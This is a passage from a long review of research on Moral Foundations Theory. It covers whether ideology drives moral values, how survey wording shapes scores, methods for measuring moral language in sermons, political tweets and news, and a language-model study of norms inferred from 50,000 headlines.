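The coefficients *a* and *c* show how stable each measure is over time. The coefficient *b* shows how well earlier politics predicts later morals, controlling for earlier morals, and *d* shows how well earlier morals predict later politics, controlling for earlier politics. If foundations drive ideology, *d* should be clearly above zero and probably larger than *b*.

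Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, applied this reasoning to three panels from two countries and found more support for the opposite direction, from political attitudes to moral foundations. Political attitudes were stable over time, and they predicted foundation scores better than foundation scores predicted them. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals* reports that ideology was two or three times better as a predictor. In their own summary, the researchers more cautiously report "some evidence" for this direction, and Hatemi warns that prediction does not prove causation.

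Haidt had already objected to the measurements in an earlier study by Hatemi, Smith and other colleagues, published in 2017. The study found that twins' foundation scores varied considerably over time, showed little sign of genetic influence and did little to explain changes in the twins' politics. In 2016, Haidt posted his review of a draft on the website of his book The Righteous Mind, arguing that nothing could repair the measurement problems in the study's first wave.

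Random measurement error could make *b* two or three times as large as *d* even if ideology had no effect on morality. Suppose that morals and politics are correlated, that neither ever changes, and that neither influences the other during the survey. If random error makes up 30% of the variation in foundation scores but only 10% of the variation in political answers, and both measures are standardized, *b* will be three times as large as *d*. This happens because a noisy foundation score captures only part of a person's real morals, and the person's politics, which is correlated with those morals, helps predict the rest.

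Hatemi and colleagues designed the 2019 study to address the measurement objections, and found no evidence that problems with the questionnaire explained the earlier results. Those results are therefore less likely to be purely an artefact, but the size of ideology's advantage is still hard to interpret. The panels also followed people who already had political views. If moral intuitions steer a teenager toward one party and then stay much the same, a survey of that person at 40 will not detect this early influence.

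The 2019 study gives good reason to doubt that foundation scores reflect a fixed moral temperament that determines people's politics, but it is less convincing as proof that politics creates morality. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that ideology may itself be intuitive, emotional and partly genetic, as Haidt and his colleagues say the foundations are.

### Which group the question brings to mind

The wording of the questions can also let politics affect the scores. Respondents answer questions about respect for authority that don't specify whose authority. In 2014, the psychologist Jeremy Frimer and his colleagues asked people to name authorities, and most of those named had conservative associations. When asked about obeying liberal authorities, liberals were more in favour than conservatives. A conservative's high authority score may therefore reflect approval of the police or the clergy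 more than a general belief in obedience.

Voelkel and Brandt (2019) tested this idea for all five foundations in *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values*. They randomly gave 542 Americans either the standard questionnaire or a version in which every item concerned liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. For instance, a general statement about justice became a statement about justice for liberals.

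The table shows how much the average score changed with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point political scale. A positive number means conservatives scored higher. The three values closest to zero were not statistically significant.

| Foundation | Items about liberals | Items about the middle class | Items about conservatives | Standard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
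| Loyalty | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Authority | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Sanctity | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The table omits care because the group made no significant difference to care scores. Liberals scored slightly higher on care across all four versions.

The slope of 0.32 for authority implies a gap of almost two points on a six-point answer scale between the most liberal and most conservative people. When the items were about liberals, the authority gap disappeared and the loyalty gap reversed, with liberals scoring higher. But the middle-class versions also showed political differences, which they should not have if group identity explained everything. Conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations, and liberals scored higher on fairness. None of these slopes differed significantly from those for the standard questionnaire, so its wording does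 not seem to have created the whole gap.

Voelkel and Brandt worried that some of the altered items measured how much people liked a group. They therefore repeated the test on 416 people using 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are easier to adapt. In one vignette, a student calls her professor a fool, and the professor is either liberal or conservative depending on the version. Conservatives judged emotional cruelty more harshly than liberals did when the victims were conservatives, and less harshly when the victims were liberals. The results changed least for sanctity violations, which conservatives rated as more wrong than liberals did in every version.

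Voelkel and Brandt conclude that people hold different moral values and also favour their own side, and that they compromise when the two conflict. This explanation fits the results better than either one alone, but Voelkel and Brandt proposed it after seeing the data. Their participants were paid online workers, and the samples leaned liberal.

National identity seems to matter as well as party. Talaifar and Swann (2019) argue that the binding foundations "know no political boundaries" and depend on how deeply people feel aligned with their country. They cite President Kennedy, a liberal who told Americans to ask what they could do for their country. In their research, deep alignment with the country shrank the moral gap between liberals and conservatives. If they are right, a low loyalty score may reflect weak attachment to the nation in someone who is very loyal to friends or a trade union.

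### Comparing acts instead of rating principles

The previous accounts try to explain the moral gap, but Blumenau and Lauderdale question how large it is when people judge particular acts. They showed representative samples of 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of violations, drawn from 74 of the vignettes, and asked which was more wrong or whether the two were about the same. For example, a man who lies about how many days he took off work might appear beside one who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

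Blumenau and Lauderdale fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank sports teams from match results. The model gives each violation a severity score. The larger the difference between two scores, the more often people pick the higher-scoring act as worse. The researchers estimated separate scores for the left and the right and compared them. They then ran the same kind of experiment on 2,321 Americans, using items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of the vignettes.

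The left's and the right's severity scores for the vignettes correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. In the United States, the correlation was 0.95 between Trump and Biden voters, and 0.82 even between strong liberals and strong conservatives. For the questionnaire items, the correlation was below 0.4 between left and right, and only 0.05 between strong liberals and strong conservatives. This last estimate is very uncertain because there were just 30 items, but the contrast with the vignettes is large.

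The right still gave more weight to loyalty than the left did, by about the same margin as on the questionnaire items, and somewhat less weight to care. But these differences were small compared with the variation between acts. People across the political spectrum considered the care, fairness and sanctity violations worse, on average, than the loyalty and authority violations. Liberals who might call sanctity irrelevant in the abstract condemned degrading acts about as much as conservatives did.

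The vignettes vary more in severity than the questionnaire items do, which helps produce high correlations. If a list runs from a mild insult to serious cruelty, two groups will rank it similarly even if they disagree about many cases in the middle. Comparing acts also removes any difference that comes from one group being stricter about everything. Such strictness may partly explain why conservatives gave harsher ratings for fairness as well as for the binding foundations when Voelkel and Brandt had people rate unaltered vignettes one at a time.

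Defenders of the theory can also point to the original vignette study, in which conservatives were clearly more concerned about sanctity. Blumenau and Lauderdale's result conflicts with this, which they attribute mainly to the original study's sample of 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 and its use of ratings. A more basic objection is that the vignettes were deliberately written to avoid political subjects, so they exclude the cases liberals and conservatives are most likely to fight over. Blumenau and Lauderdale regard this as an advantage, since people's answers about abortion may repeat what their party has taught them.

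That is a fair reason to leave abortion out of a test of basic intuitions, but it limits the conclusion. People on the left and right can agree that insulting a professor is less serious than hurting a dog and still have a moral disagreement about abortion. But their broad agreement on everyday acts makes it harder to believe that their basic moral intuitions are fundamentally different.

### What the rival accounts imply for text

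If liberals and conservatives disagree because they rely on different moral foundations, conservative writers should use the language of loyalty, authority and sanctity more than liberal writers do, on many topics and about people on either side. Counting moral words would then be a reasonable way to compare the two groups' values.

If the disagreement is about who the victims are, a word count could miss it. One report of a police shooting may describe the grief of the dead man's family, while another describes officers who fear for their lives. Under a moral foundations dictionary, both would count as care. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to record who suffers in each story and who causes the suffering. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers behind the vulnerability studies, says in Buffalo Insights that media framing of a target as vulnerable or invulnerable could meaningfully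 change people's judgments. A news story can frame a target this way without using an explicitly moral word.

If group identity drives political disagreement, people's moral language would depend on who is involved. A columnist might demand respect for the presidency while an ally holds it, then praise defiance once an opponent does. The count of authority words would then depend partly on which party was in power when the columns were written. To separate values from partisanship, researchers would need to compare how the same outlets write about similar conduct by allies and opponents.

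Blumenau and Lauderdale's results suggest that political writing may exaggerate differences in everyday moral judgment. An editorial resembles the questionnaire more than the vignettes, because its writer states principles and defends a position. Two editorialists who appeal to opposing principles in print may still react similarly to a man who leaves his dog out in the rain.

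## Sermons, speeches and news: whether written language shows the difference

In the last of their four 2009 studies, Graham and colleagues counted moral words in sermons. They had first tried speeches from the Republican and Democratic conventions, but these contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political centre that the researchers could not find anything distinctive through simple word counts. Preachers, by contrast, tell a like-minded congregation how to live, and they generally write their own sermons. The researchers found 69 sermons from Unitarian Universalist churches, which scholars regard as the most liberal denomination, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, the most conservative major denomination. Most dated from 2003 to 2006.

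The researchers wrote a dictionary of 295 words and word stems, each assigned to one foundation, before they read any of the sermons. They collected synonyms and antonyms for each foundation, then cut words that were only distantly related or had mainly non-moral meanings. "Just", for example, more often means "only" than "fair". A program then counted each foundation's matches in each sermon and divided by the sermon's total number of words.

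Four raters also read 3,281 uses of the 23 words that contributed most to the differences, without knowing which church each passage came from. They scored a passage 1 if it supported the foundation, −1 if it rejected it, and 0 if it was unclear or irrelevant.

| Foundation | Share of words, Unitarian | Share of words, Baptist | Rating in context, Unitarian | Rating in context, Baptist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
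| Care | 0.44% | 0.26% | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Fairness | 0.22% | 0.10% | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Loyalty | 0.52% | 0.22% | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Authority | 0.46% | 0.98% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

The counts fit the theory for every foundation except loyalty. The Unitarians used more than twice as many loyalty words as the Baptists, but the ratings reversed that result. Unitarians often said "group" or "individual" to defend a person's independence from the group.

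The two denominations also differ in theology, and the study cannot separate the effects of theology from those of politics. For sanctity, the raters checked the words "holy", "sin", "sins" and "sinner", and the authority words included "father" and "law". A Baptist preacher needs these words to talk about God, whatever his politics. The care ratings are even weaker evidence, because they covered only "war" and words beginning with "violen". Unitarians who said "war" mostly meant Iraq. The Baptists used the word 18 times, never about Iraq and usually about a battle between heaven and hell. Their negative score is therefore poor evidence that they cared less about suffering.

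### How a word count goes wrong, and what replaced it

If a wedding guest says, "No leader, no law and no tradition should keep these two apart," three of the twelve words are on the authority list. A program would score the sentence at 25% for authority, about 25 times the rate in the Baptist sermons, although the guest is rejecting authority. Searching for word stems causes other errors. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, point out that a search for "happ*" finds both "happy" and "happened".

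The choice of dictionary matters too. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three commonly used dictionaries. The original, by then nearly 600 words long, and its successor of more than 2,000 words share only 281. About 90% of the words in the third appear in neither of the others. The 2009 list put both "father" and "mother" under authority, but its successor puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care, which builds a stereotype into the measurement.

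Trained classifiers use the whole passage rather than a fixed list of words. People label thousands of passages with the foundations they contain, and a model learns to predict those labels. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs, Mformer, on 87,135 labelled passages from Twitter, news and Reddit. Given one passage that contains a foundation and one that does not, Mformer scores the one that contains it higher 83% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than every dictionary, but the figure fell to between 71% and 75% on news sentences.

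Switching methods can change a study's findings. In Reddit posts about family and marriage disputes, the 2,000-word dictionary identified every foundation except fairness as prominent, while Mformer identified only loyalty.

Another successor, FrameAxis, works with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each foundation, researchers average the vectors of some virtue words, such as "compassion", and subtract the average for some vice words, such as "cruelty". The result is an axis running from vice to virtue:

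A = mean(virtue vectors) − mean(vice vectors)

Each word *w* in a text then gets a score *s(w)* between −1 and 1, according to how closely its vector points along the axis. Two averages over all the words describe the text:

Bias = average of s(w)

Intensity = average of (s(w) − B₀)²

Here B₀ is the bias of the whole collection of texts. Bias shows which end of the axis a text leans toward, and intensity shows how far its words are from the usual level in either direction. A story full of both kindness and cruelty could have a bias near zero and a high intensity. Negation remains a problem because "This is not fair" scores as fair.

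Researchers disagree about how well word vectors work. Wang and Inbar used a related method, which measures how close a text is to a few seed words for each virtue and vice. They cite a test in which its scores matched those of human coders much better than word counts did. Nguyen and colleagues found that a method of this type was the least accurate they compared, barely better than chance. The two teams used different vectors, so the details of the set-up may matter more than the general approach.

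### Frimer's replications

The sermon study was small and compared two denominations at opposite ends of American Protestant culture. In *Do liberals and conservatives use different moral languages?*, Frimer (2019) ran two much more powerful replications in religious settings and six extensions to politics, the media and organizations. On average, 30% of the original results replicated, and the effects were 38 times smaller.

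He then ran a meta-analysis with a sample of 303,680. Conservatives used more sanctity words than liberals (r = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.19) and slightly more authority words (0.05, from 0.02 to 0.09). They used fewer loyalty words (−0.08, from −0.10 to −0.05), the opposite of what the theory predicts. The two groups did not differ reliably in their use of care words (0.00, from −0.02 to 0.02) or fairness words (−0.03, from −0.06 to 0.01).

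Even the largest of these correlations, 0.14 for sanctity words, is small. Squaring it shows that politics and sanctity words share about 2% of their variance. For authority words the figure is 0.25%. The corresponding figures in the surveys from outside the United States were 13% and 15%.

The drop was less uniform across foundations than "38 times" suggests. The sermon study's gap in sanctity words is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.42, three times Frimer's pooled figure. The average probably fell so far because the effects for other foundations vanished or changed sign. The loyalty result may also be partly an artefact, since the raw count in the sermons went in the same wrong direction until people read the words in context.

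Random error in the dictionaries must also account for some of the shrinkage. If word counts correlated at only 0.5 with the moral content that a careful reader would find, a real correlation of 0.28 between politics and moral content would appear as 0.14. But correcting for this error would not reveal a political difference in care or fairness, because their correlations are zero and would stay zero when doubled.

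### Citizens, members of Congress and candidates

Ordinary people's writing fits the theory better. Kraft (2018), in *Measuring Morality in Political Attitude Expression*, used a dictionary to measure moral language in open-ended answers to the 2012 American National Election Study. This language differed by ideology even though nobody had asked the respondents about morality.

In *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, Sterling and Jost analysed 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 US residents. Liberals expressed concerns about fairness more often than conservatives, who more often expressed concerns about loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gaps in loyalty and authority were wider among politically sophisticated people, much as political interest widens the moral gap in surveys. Liberals used more care language than conservatives at low levels of sophistication but less at high levels.

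Politicians do not follow this pattern. Sterling and Jost examined 59,000 tweets from 388 members of Congress and found that liberal legislators used more words about care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, while conservatives used more words about authority. Wang and Inbar analysed 687,360 tweets that members of Congress posted between January 2016 and January 2018, and found that Democrats used more moral language for every foundation, by 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations. They also analysed 2.6 million floor speeches from 1981 to 2017, where the only significant party gaps were in positive words about care and fairness, which Democrats used more.

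The predicted difference reappeared in presidential primaries. Hackenburg, Brady and Tsakiris (2023), in *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks*, counted moral words in 139,412 tweets by 39 candidates from the 2016 and 2020 contests. In 2016, care accounted for 39% of the average Democrat's moral words and 31% of the average Republican's, while authority accounted for 14% and 23%. Loyalty was the only foundation without a statistically significant gap.

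The table shows which side used more moral language of each kind.

| Texts | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies (Frimer) | No clear gap | No clear gap | Liberals | Conservatives | Conservatives |
| Residents' tweets (Sterling and Jost) | Varies | Liberals | Conservatives | Conservatives | Conservatives |
| Congressional tweets, 2014 (Sterling and Jost) | Liberals | Liberals | Liberals | Conservatives | Liberals |
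| Congressional tweets, 2016–18 (Wang and Inbar) | Democrats | Democrats | Democrats | Democrats | Democrats |
| Floor speeches, 1981–2017 (Wang and Inbar) | Democrats, positive words only | Democrats, positive words only | No clear gap | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Primary candidates' tweets, as a share of moral words (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Democrats | Democrats | No clear gap | Republicans | Republicans |

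The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Wang and Inbar measured how much moral language politicians used, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured how each candidate divided it among the foundations. Suppose a Democrat uses four care words and two authority words in a speech, and a Republican uses one of each. The Democrat has used more authority words, but authority makes up a third of the Democrat's moral language and half of the Republican's. Wang and Inbar's figures may reflect such a difference in emphasis, since the Democrats' lead was largest for unfairness words and smallest for positive loyalty words.

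Hackenburg and colleagues also used a design that favours large effects. They averaged many tweets for each candidate and compared the candidates, which smooths out most of the noise in single messages. The gap in care was 2.35 standard deviations, but this describes how candidates differ, and guessing a candidate's party from one tweet would be much harder. They also dropped 83 words they considered too generic, such as "president", and acknowledge that this may have removed moral words that the candidates shared.

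### Partisan news

Mokhberian, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Framing and Ideological Bias of News*, applied FrameAxis to 3,242 headlines about immigration and 29,345 about elections, published by liberal and conservative outlets mostly in 2016 and 2017. A simple classifier using only the moral scores correctly identified which side a headline came from 69% of the time for immigration and 66% for elections, compared with about half by guessing.

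Liberal and conservative language differs, but often not in the predicted direction. Liberal headlines had higher sanctity intensity, leaning toward degradation, while conservative ones leaned toward purity. Liberal headlines about elections also had higher authority intensity, and conservative ones had higher care intensity, leaning toward harm. Mokhberian and colleagues see their results as support for the survey findings. That interpretation is generous, because the results mainly show that sanctity language separates the two sides, which could be true whichever side used more of it.

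Their word lists include "illegal" among the vice words for authority, and "immigrant" and "foreign" among those for loyalty, so a headline about immigration can score as disloyal simply by naming its subject.

News reporters also avoid openly moral words, and convey moral judgments through the events they choose to report. In *MOKA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people annotate these events instead of counting words. They used 474 articles from 63 outlets, grouped so that each story had coverage from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing outlet. For each event, the annotators recorded who acted, who was affected and which foundation was involved. One article reported that a court had invalidated the Defense of Marriage Act. The annotators coded this event as care and fairness toward same-sex couples, although "invalidated" sounds harmful on its own.

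Strongly partisan outlets reported more moral events per hundred words than centrist ones. Left-leaning outlets focused more on care and harm, and right-leaning outlets more on authority and subversion. This is some of the better textual evidence for the theory, because all three outlets in each group covered the same story.

The annotations also test the rival idea that political camps differ over who the victims are. Left-wing outlets reported relatively more cases of people on the right harming people on the left, while right-wing outlets reported relatively more cases of the opposite. But outlets of every leaning, including centrist ones, reported more harm by the right against the left than by the left against the right. That may reflect editors' choices, the events themselves, or who held power at the time, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

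### Why people differ more in surveys than in print

People who take a questionnaire answer questions about every foundation, while a writer uses only the moral words relevant to the topic. Zhang and colleagues found little sanctity language in the news and a lot of authority language, because so much news is about politicians. Sanctity does come up on a few subjects, such as stem-cell research. Wang and Inbar note that in *New York Times* opinion articles on this research, only its opponents used sanctity language, and they used it rarely. Averaging over every subject that Congress or a newspaper covers makes such differences look smaller.

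Words from the same foundation can relate to different topics. The most common sanctity words included "clean", "corruption" and "food" among the 2020 Democratic candidates, and "religious", "prayers" and "God" among the 2016 Republicans. A dictionary count adds all of these together, although a promise of clean energy has little to do with the chastity and piety that the questionnaire covers.

The audience also matters. Candidates in a primary mostly need their own party's voters, but a general election rewards broader appeals. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* (Kraft and Klemmensen, 2023) cites research by Benjamin Enke showing that differences in presidential candidates' moral language tend to fade after the primaries. Convention speakers, unlike survey respondents, are trying to win votes, and they address a wide audience as well as the party faithful, which may be why Graham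 and colleagues found their speeches so unhelpful.

Politicians also change their moral language as their party gains or loses power. Wang and Inbar found that the minority party in each chamber of Congress used more moral language of most kinds. The main exception was positive authority words, such as "respect" and "obey", which the majority used more in both chambers. Control of the presidency mattered much less. The party out of the White House used slightly more fairness language and positive authority words, and the president's party used slightly more positive loyalty words. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, Democrats' tweets about harm and unfairness rose by 0.45 standard deviations, more than the average gap between the parties in any category. Studies that sample different years could therefore reach different conclusions about the parties' values.

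Much political writing is about opponents, and writers attack them with whichever moral words suit the target. Trump used more fairness language than any other Republican candidate in 2016, but the fairness words he used most included "dishonest", "biased", "unfair" and "liar". He was accusing people of cheating, which does not imply that he valued fairness more than his rivals did. This problem affects surveys less because most survey items name no party, although Voelkel and Brandt showed that answers shift when items do name one.

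In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 408,464 episodes from six American stations. Eight features, including hostility toward each party, support for each party's views, blame and inflammatory language, explained 73% of the variation in how liberal or conservative the coverage was. That figure is high partly because a programme that supports Republican views is almost conservative by definition. The differences between stations are more informative. MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they supported Democratic positions, while Fox News supported Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones. So counts of words like "unfair" could differ greatly between two stations that care equally about fairness.

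Finally, the two sides can use a word equally often and mean different things by it. Kraft and Klemmensen took sentences containing moral words from American and British political speeches, removed the moral words, and compared what remained. Liberal and conservative politicians used similar moral terms, but in different contexts. The difference was clearest for loyalty in the United States and fairness in Britain, and it was greater when politicians spoke to supporters than when they addressed the nation. Word counts don't show this difference, but a language model learns what words mean from the words around them. It could therefore learn a political difference in the meaning of "fairness" even from texts in which both sides use the word equally often.

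## Norms inferred from 50,000 headlines, by political leaning and reliability

Headlines rarely state moral judgments, so counting their moral words reveals little about the norms they bring to mind. In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write the unspoken norms behind a situation, ran it on 50,000 news headlines, and tested whether the resulting norms varied with the outlet's politics and reliability. Most of the political differences they found were in the direction that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, but they were tiny.

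### How workers wrote and labelled the rules

The researchers, based at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started with 104,000 situations, each about a sentence long. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, r/confessions and r/AmItheAsshole. On the second, people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Another 30,000 were sentences from short stories about everyday life, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Typical examples are "banning my ex from my Spotify account" and "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home".

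Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb inspired by it. Each rule had to contain a judgment and an action, make sense without the situation, and explain good or bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. It also had to apply beyond that situation, so a rule about sharing your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother was too specific. Rules for the same situation could lead to different judgments of it. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", one rule is that injuring a person is unacceptable and another is that it is OK to want revenge. In all, the workers wrote 292,000 rules, about 260,000 of them unique.

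Workers then labelled the rules in 12 ways. For one label, they chose which of the original five moral foundations fit the rule, and they could pick none, several or all. The instructions gave an example for each foundation, such as, for loyalty, a cheerleader who boos her own team. Some of these examples came from the literature on Moral Foundations Theory, so the workers learned from the theory what counts as loyalty or sanctity. Other labels recorded whether a rule was about morality, social convention or advice, whether the action was legal, how much cultural pressure surrounded it, and what share of people would probably agree with the rule.

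### How the model produced norms

Forbes and colleagues took GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and trained it further on these rules. It is a very small model by today's standards. Each training example was a line of text containing a situation, some labels and a rule, with a special symbol for each label. As in pretraining, the model learned to predict each item from the ones before it. Given a new situation *s*, it could then produce labels *b* and a rule *r*:

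p(b, r | s) = p(b | s) × p(r | b, s)

The first term on the right is the probability of the labels given the situation. The second is the probability of the rule given the situation and the labels. For "Punching someone", a likely result is the care label followed by "It is unacceptable to injure a person".

People rated the model's output for situations that were not in its training data. Its rules averaged 2.53 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 1.25 for rules drawn at random from the dataset. Its foundation labels scored 0.84 for agreement with the raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. The workers' labels for the randomly drawn rules scored the same, so the model labelled its rules about as well as the workers had labelled theirs.

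Those ratings covered situations like the ones in the training data, which are mostly about friends, partners and families. The Dear Abby titles at least read like headlines, but they are about party guests and wedding invitations rather than Congress.

### What the headlines showed

Forbes and colleagues drew 50,000 headlines at random from *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019), a collection of 713,534 English-language articles gathered from 194 outlets in several countries between February and November 2018. The outlets ranged from mainstream newspapers to conspiracy sites. The researchers took each outlet's political leaning and factual reliability from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, and put both on five-point scales. The model then generated norms and labels for every headline.

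In the table, a positive correlation in the second column means the label was more common for outlets further to the right. The third column gives the square of that correlation. A positive number in the last column means the label was more common for more reliable outlets, after controlling for leaning.

| Label of the generated norm | Correlation with right leaning | Shared variance | Correlation with reliability |
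|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.050 | 0.25% | Not significant |
| Care | −0.033 | 0.11% | −0.016 |
| Loyalty | 0.026 | 0.07% | −0.007 |
| Sanctity | 0.014 | 0.02% | −0.017 |
| Authority | Not significant | – | Not significant |
| Morality or ethics | −0.069 | 0.48% | −0.022 |
| Social norms | 0.019 | 0.04% | −0.006 |
| "It is what it is" | 0.039 | 0.15% | −0.007 |
| Advice | 0.031 | 0.10% | 0.033 |

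Forbes and colleagues wrote that these results "strongly corroborate" the 2009 surveys of liberals and conservatives. Four of the five foundations lean the predicted way, but even for fairness, which has the strongest correlation, an outlet's politics accounts for 0.25% of the variance. Suppose half the headlines came from the left and half from the right, and 20% of all headlines evoked a fairness norm. A correlation of −0.050 would then mean that 22% of headlines on the left and 18% on the right evoked one. For sanctity, the same assumptions would give 19.4% on the left and 20.6% on the right.

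The correlation for fairness was almost five times as large in the surveys from outside the United States as in the headlines. Authority had the strongest link to politics in those surveys but no significant link in the headlines. The headline results also differ from Frimer's pooled word counts, which showed no reliable gap in care or fairness. Errors in the model's labels probably weakened the correlations somewhat, but even if the true correlation for fairness were twice as large, it would explain only 1% of the variance.

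It is also unclear how many of these correlations differ reliably from zero. With 50,000 independent observations, a correlation has to reach about 0.009 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The smallest value that Forbes and colleagues report as significant is 0.006, so they probably counted several norms per headline. But norms for the same headline are not independent, and neither are headlines from the same outlet, because its editors' interests and style affect them all. At most 154 of the outlets had ratings. If differences between outlets accounted for only 1% of the variation in a label, the margin of error would be about twice as large as for independent headlines, and the sanctity result could easily be chance. If they accounted for 5%, fairness would be the only foundation with a clear political difference.

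### What the correlations measure

The norms are a model's output, not a record of readers' beliefs or editors' intentions. Given a hypothetical headline reporting that a governor has refused to enforce a federal immigration law, the model might produce a norm about obeying the law, keeping families together, or keeping promises to voters. Different readers would think of different norms, and the outlet may have wanted to promote none of them.

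The model also generated norms from the headline alone. If a left-wing site and a right-wing site had run the same headline, the model would have given every norm the same probability for both. The analysis can show that the two sides report different events or describe them in different words, but not that they judge the same event differently, which is closer to what the theory is about.

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2018, so left-leaning outlets had more opponents in power to accuse of wrongdoing. Stories about corrupt officials would naturally evoke norms about morality and fairness, the two labels most closely tied to left-leaning outlets. Wang and Inbar also found that the party out of power in Congress tends to use more moral language. Because the headlines cover only ten months under one government, they cannot show whether the pattern would reverse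 under another.

### Whose judgments the dataset records

Only 137 workers helped build the dataset. 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, 55% were women, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America, but 137 people are a narrow base for a model of social norms even there.

To see whether a worker's background affected the labels, the researchers had 50 workers label each of 400 rules. They used the voting record of each worker's state as a stand-in for the worker's own politics. Women, city dwellers and workers in more Democratic states expected more people to share a rule's judgment of an action, with standardized coefficients of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. These effects are small but larger than any correlation between the headlines' norms and the outlets' politics. Because they concern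 expected agreement rather than the foundations, they suggest only that the workers' backgrounds could matter as much as the differences under study.

Most of the 292,000 rules had a single annotator. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, went back to the 400 rules with 50 annotators each and measured how consistently people had estimated public agreement. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

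α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The result was −0.032, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This shows that one worker's estimate of public opinion is almost useless as a measure of it. The workers may still have had norms in common, because people can agree that a rule is right and guess differently about how many others accept it.

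Galarnyk and colleagues also asked 11 language models the same question and compared each model's answers with the most common answer in various groups of annotators. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29, and eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year. The age result is suggestive, since only 26 annotators were in that group. The income result is weaker, since only 15 annotators were in that group and the other three models came closest to people earning under $30,000.

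### The dispute over outlet ratings

The headline study also depends on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, point out that one man, Dave Van Zandt, owns the site and makes all its final decisions. The site says its approach is "not a tested scientific method", yet researchers often describe it as an independent fact-checking organization. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found 372 papers that mention or use it, and none that adequately described the ratings as one person's opinions.

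Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings can rest on as few as ten headlines and five stories per outlet, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022). *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) compared the site's credibility ratings with the English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources and found only weak agreement. That list classes Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable.

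The way the site calculated bias creates a more specific problem for the headline study. In 2019, Nørregaard and colleagues reported that the site averaged four scores, for biased wording and headlines, factual accuracy and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation. As late as 2024, the site's worked example gave CNN scores of 4, 4, 9 and 5, for an average of 5.5, or "moderate left bias". An outlet could therefore be rated further left or right partly because of its headlines, which Forbes and colleagues then analysed. Failed fact checks also pushed an outlet away from the centre, so controlling for leaning does not fully separate reliability from politics. The site has since changed its formula, but one-sidedness still makes up 10% of its factual score.

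Other raters nevertheless rank outlets in a similar order. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of quality ratings, including the site's, and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. A single underlying dimension accounted for 68% of the variation in an expanded version of the ratings. For political leaning, *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 between the site's ratings and scores that annotators gave outlets after reading 15 articles from each.

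This agreement would not reassure Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues, who argue that the ratings seem accurate because they match familiar ideas about the press, including that of a liberal media, which conservative campaigners spent decades promoting. Lin and colleagues concede that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in any combined score. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that the site places many outlets on the wrong side of the political spectrum. The ratings are probably good enough for a rough comparison of left and right, but much less suitable for interpreting a correlation of 0.02 with reliability.

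An outlet's rating is also weak evidence about the reliability of any one headline. Nørregaard and colleagues rated whole outlets because checking individual articles takes experts too long. Lin and colleagues note that unreliable sites often republish accurate reports from agencies such as the Associated Press. In the headline data, such a report counts as unreliable news.

### Moral language and unreliable news

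Headlines from less reliable outlets evoked slightly more norms about morality, care and sanctity, and slightly fewer that amounted to advice. Forbes and colleagues saw this as matching the findings of *Separating Facts from Fiction* (Volkova, Shaffer and colleagues, 2017), which compared tweets from trusted and suspicious news accounts. The match is partial, because Volkova and colleagues did not measure advice.

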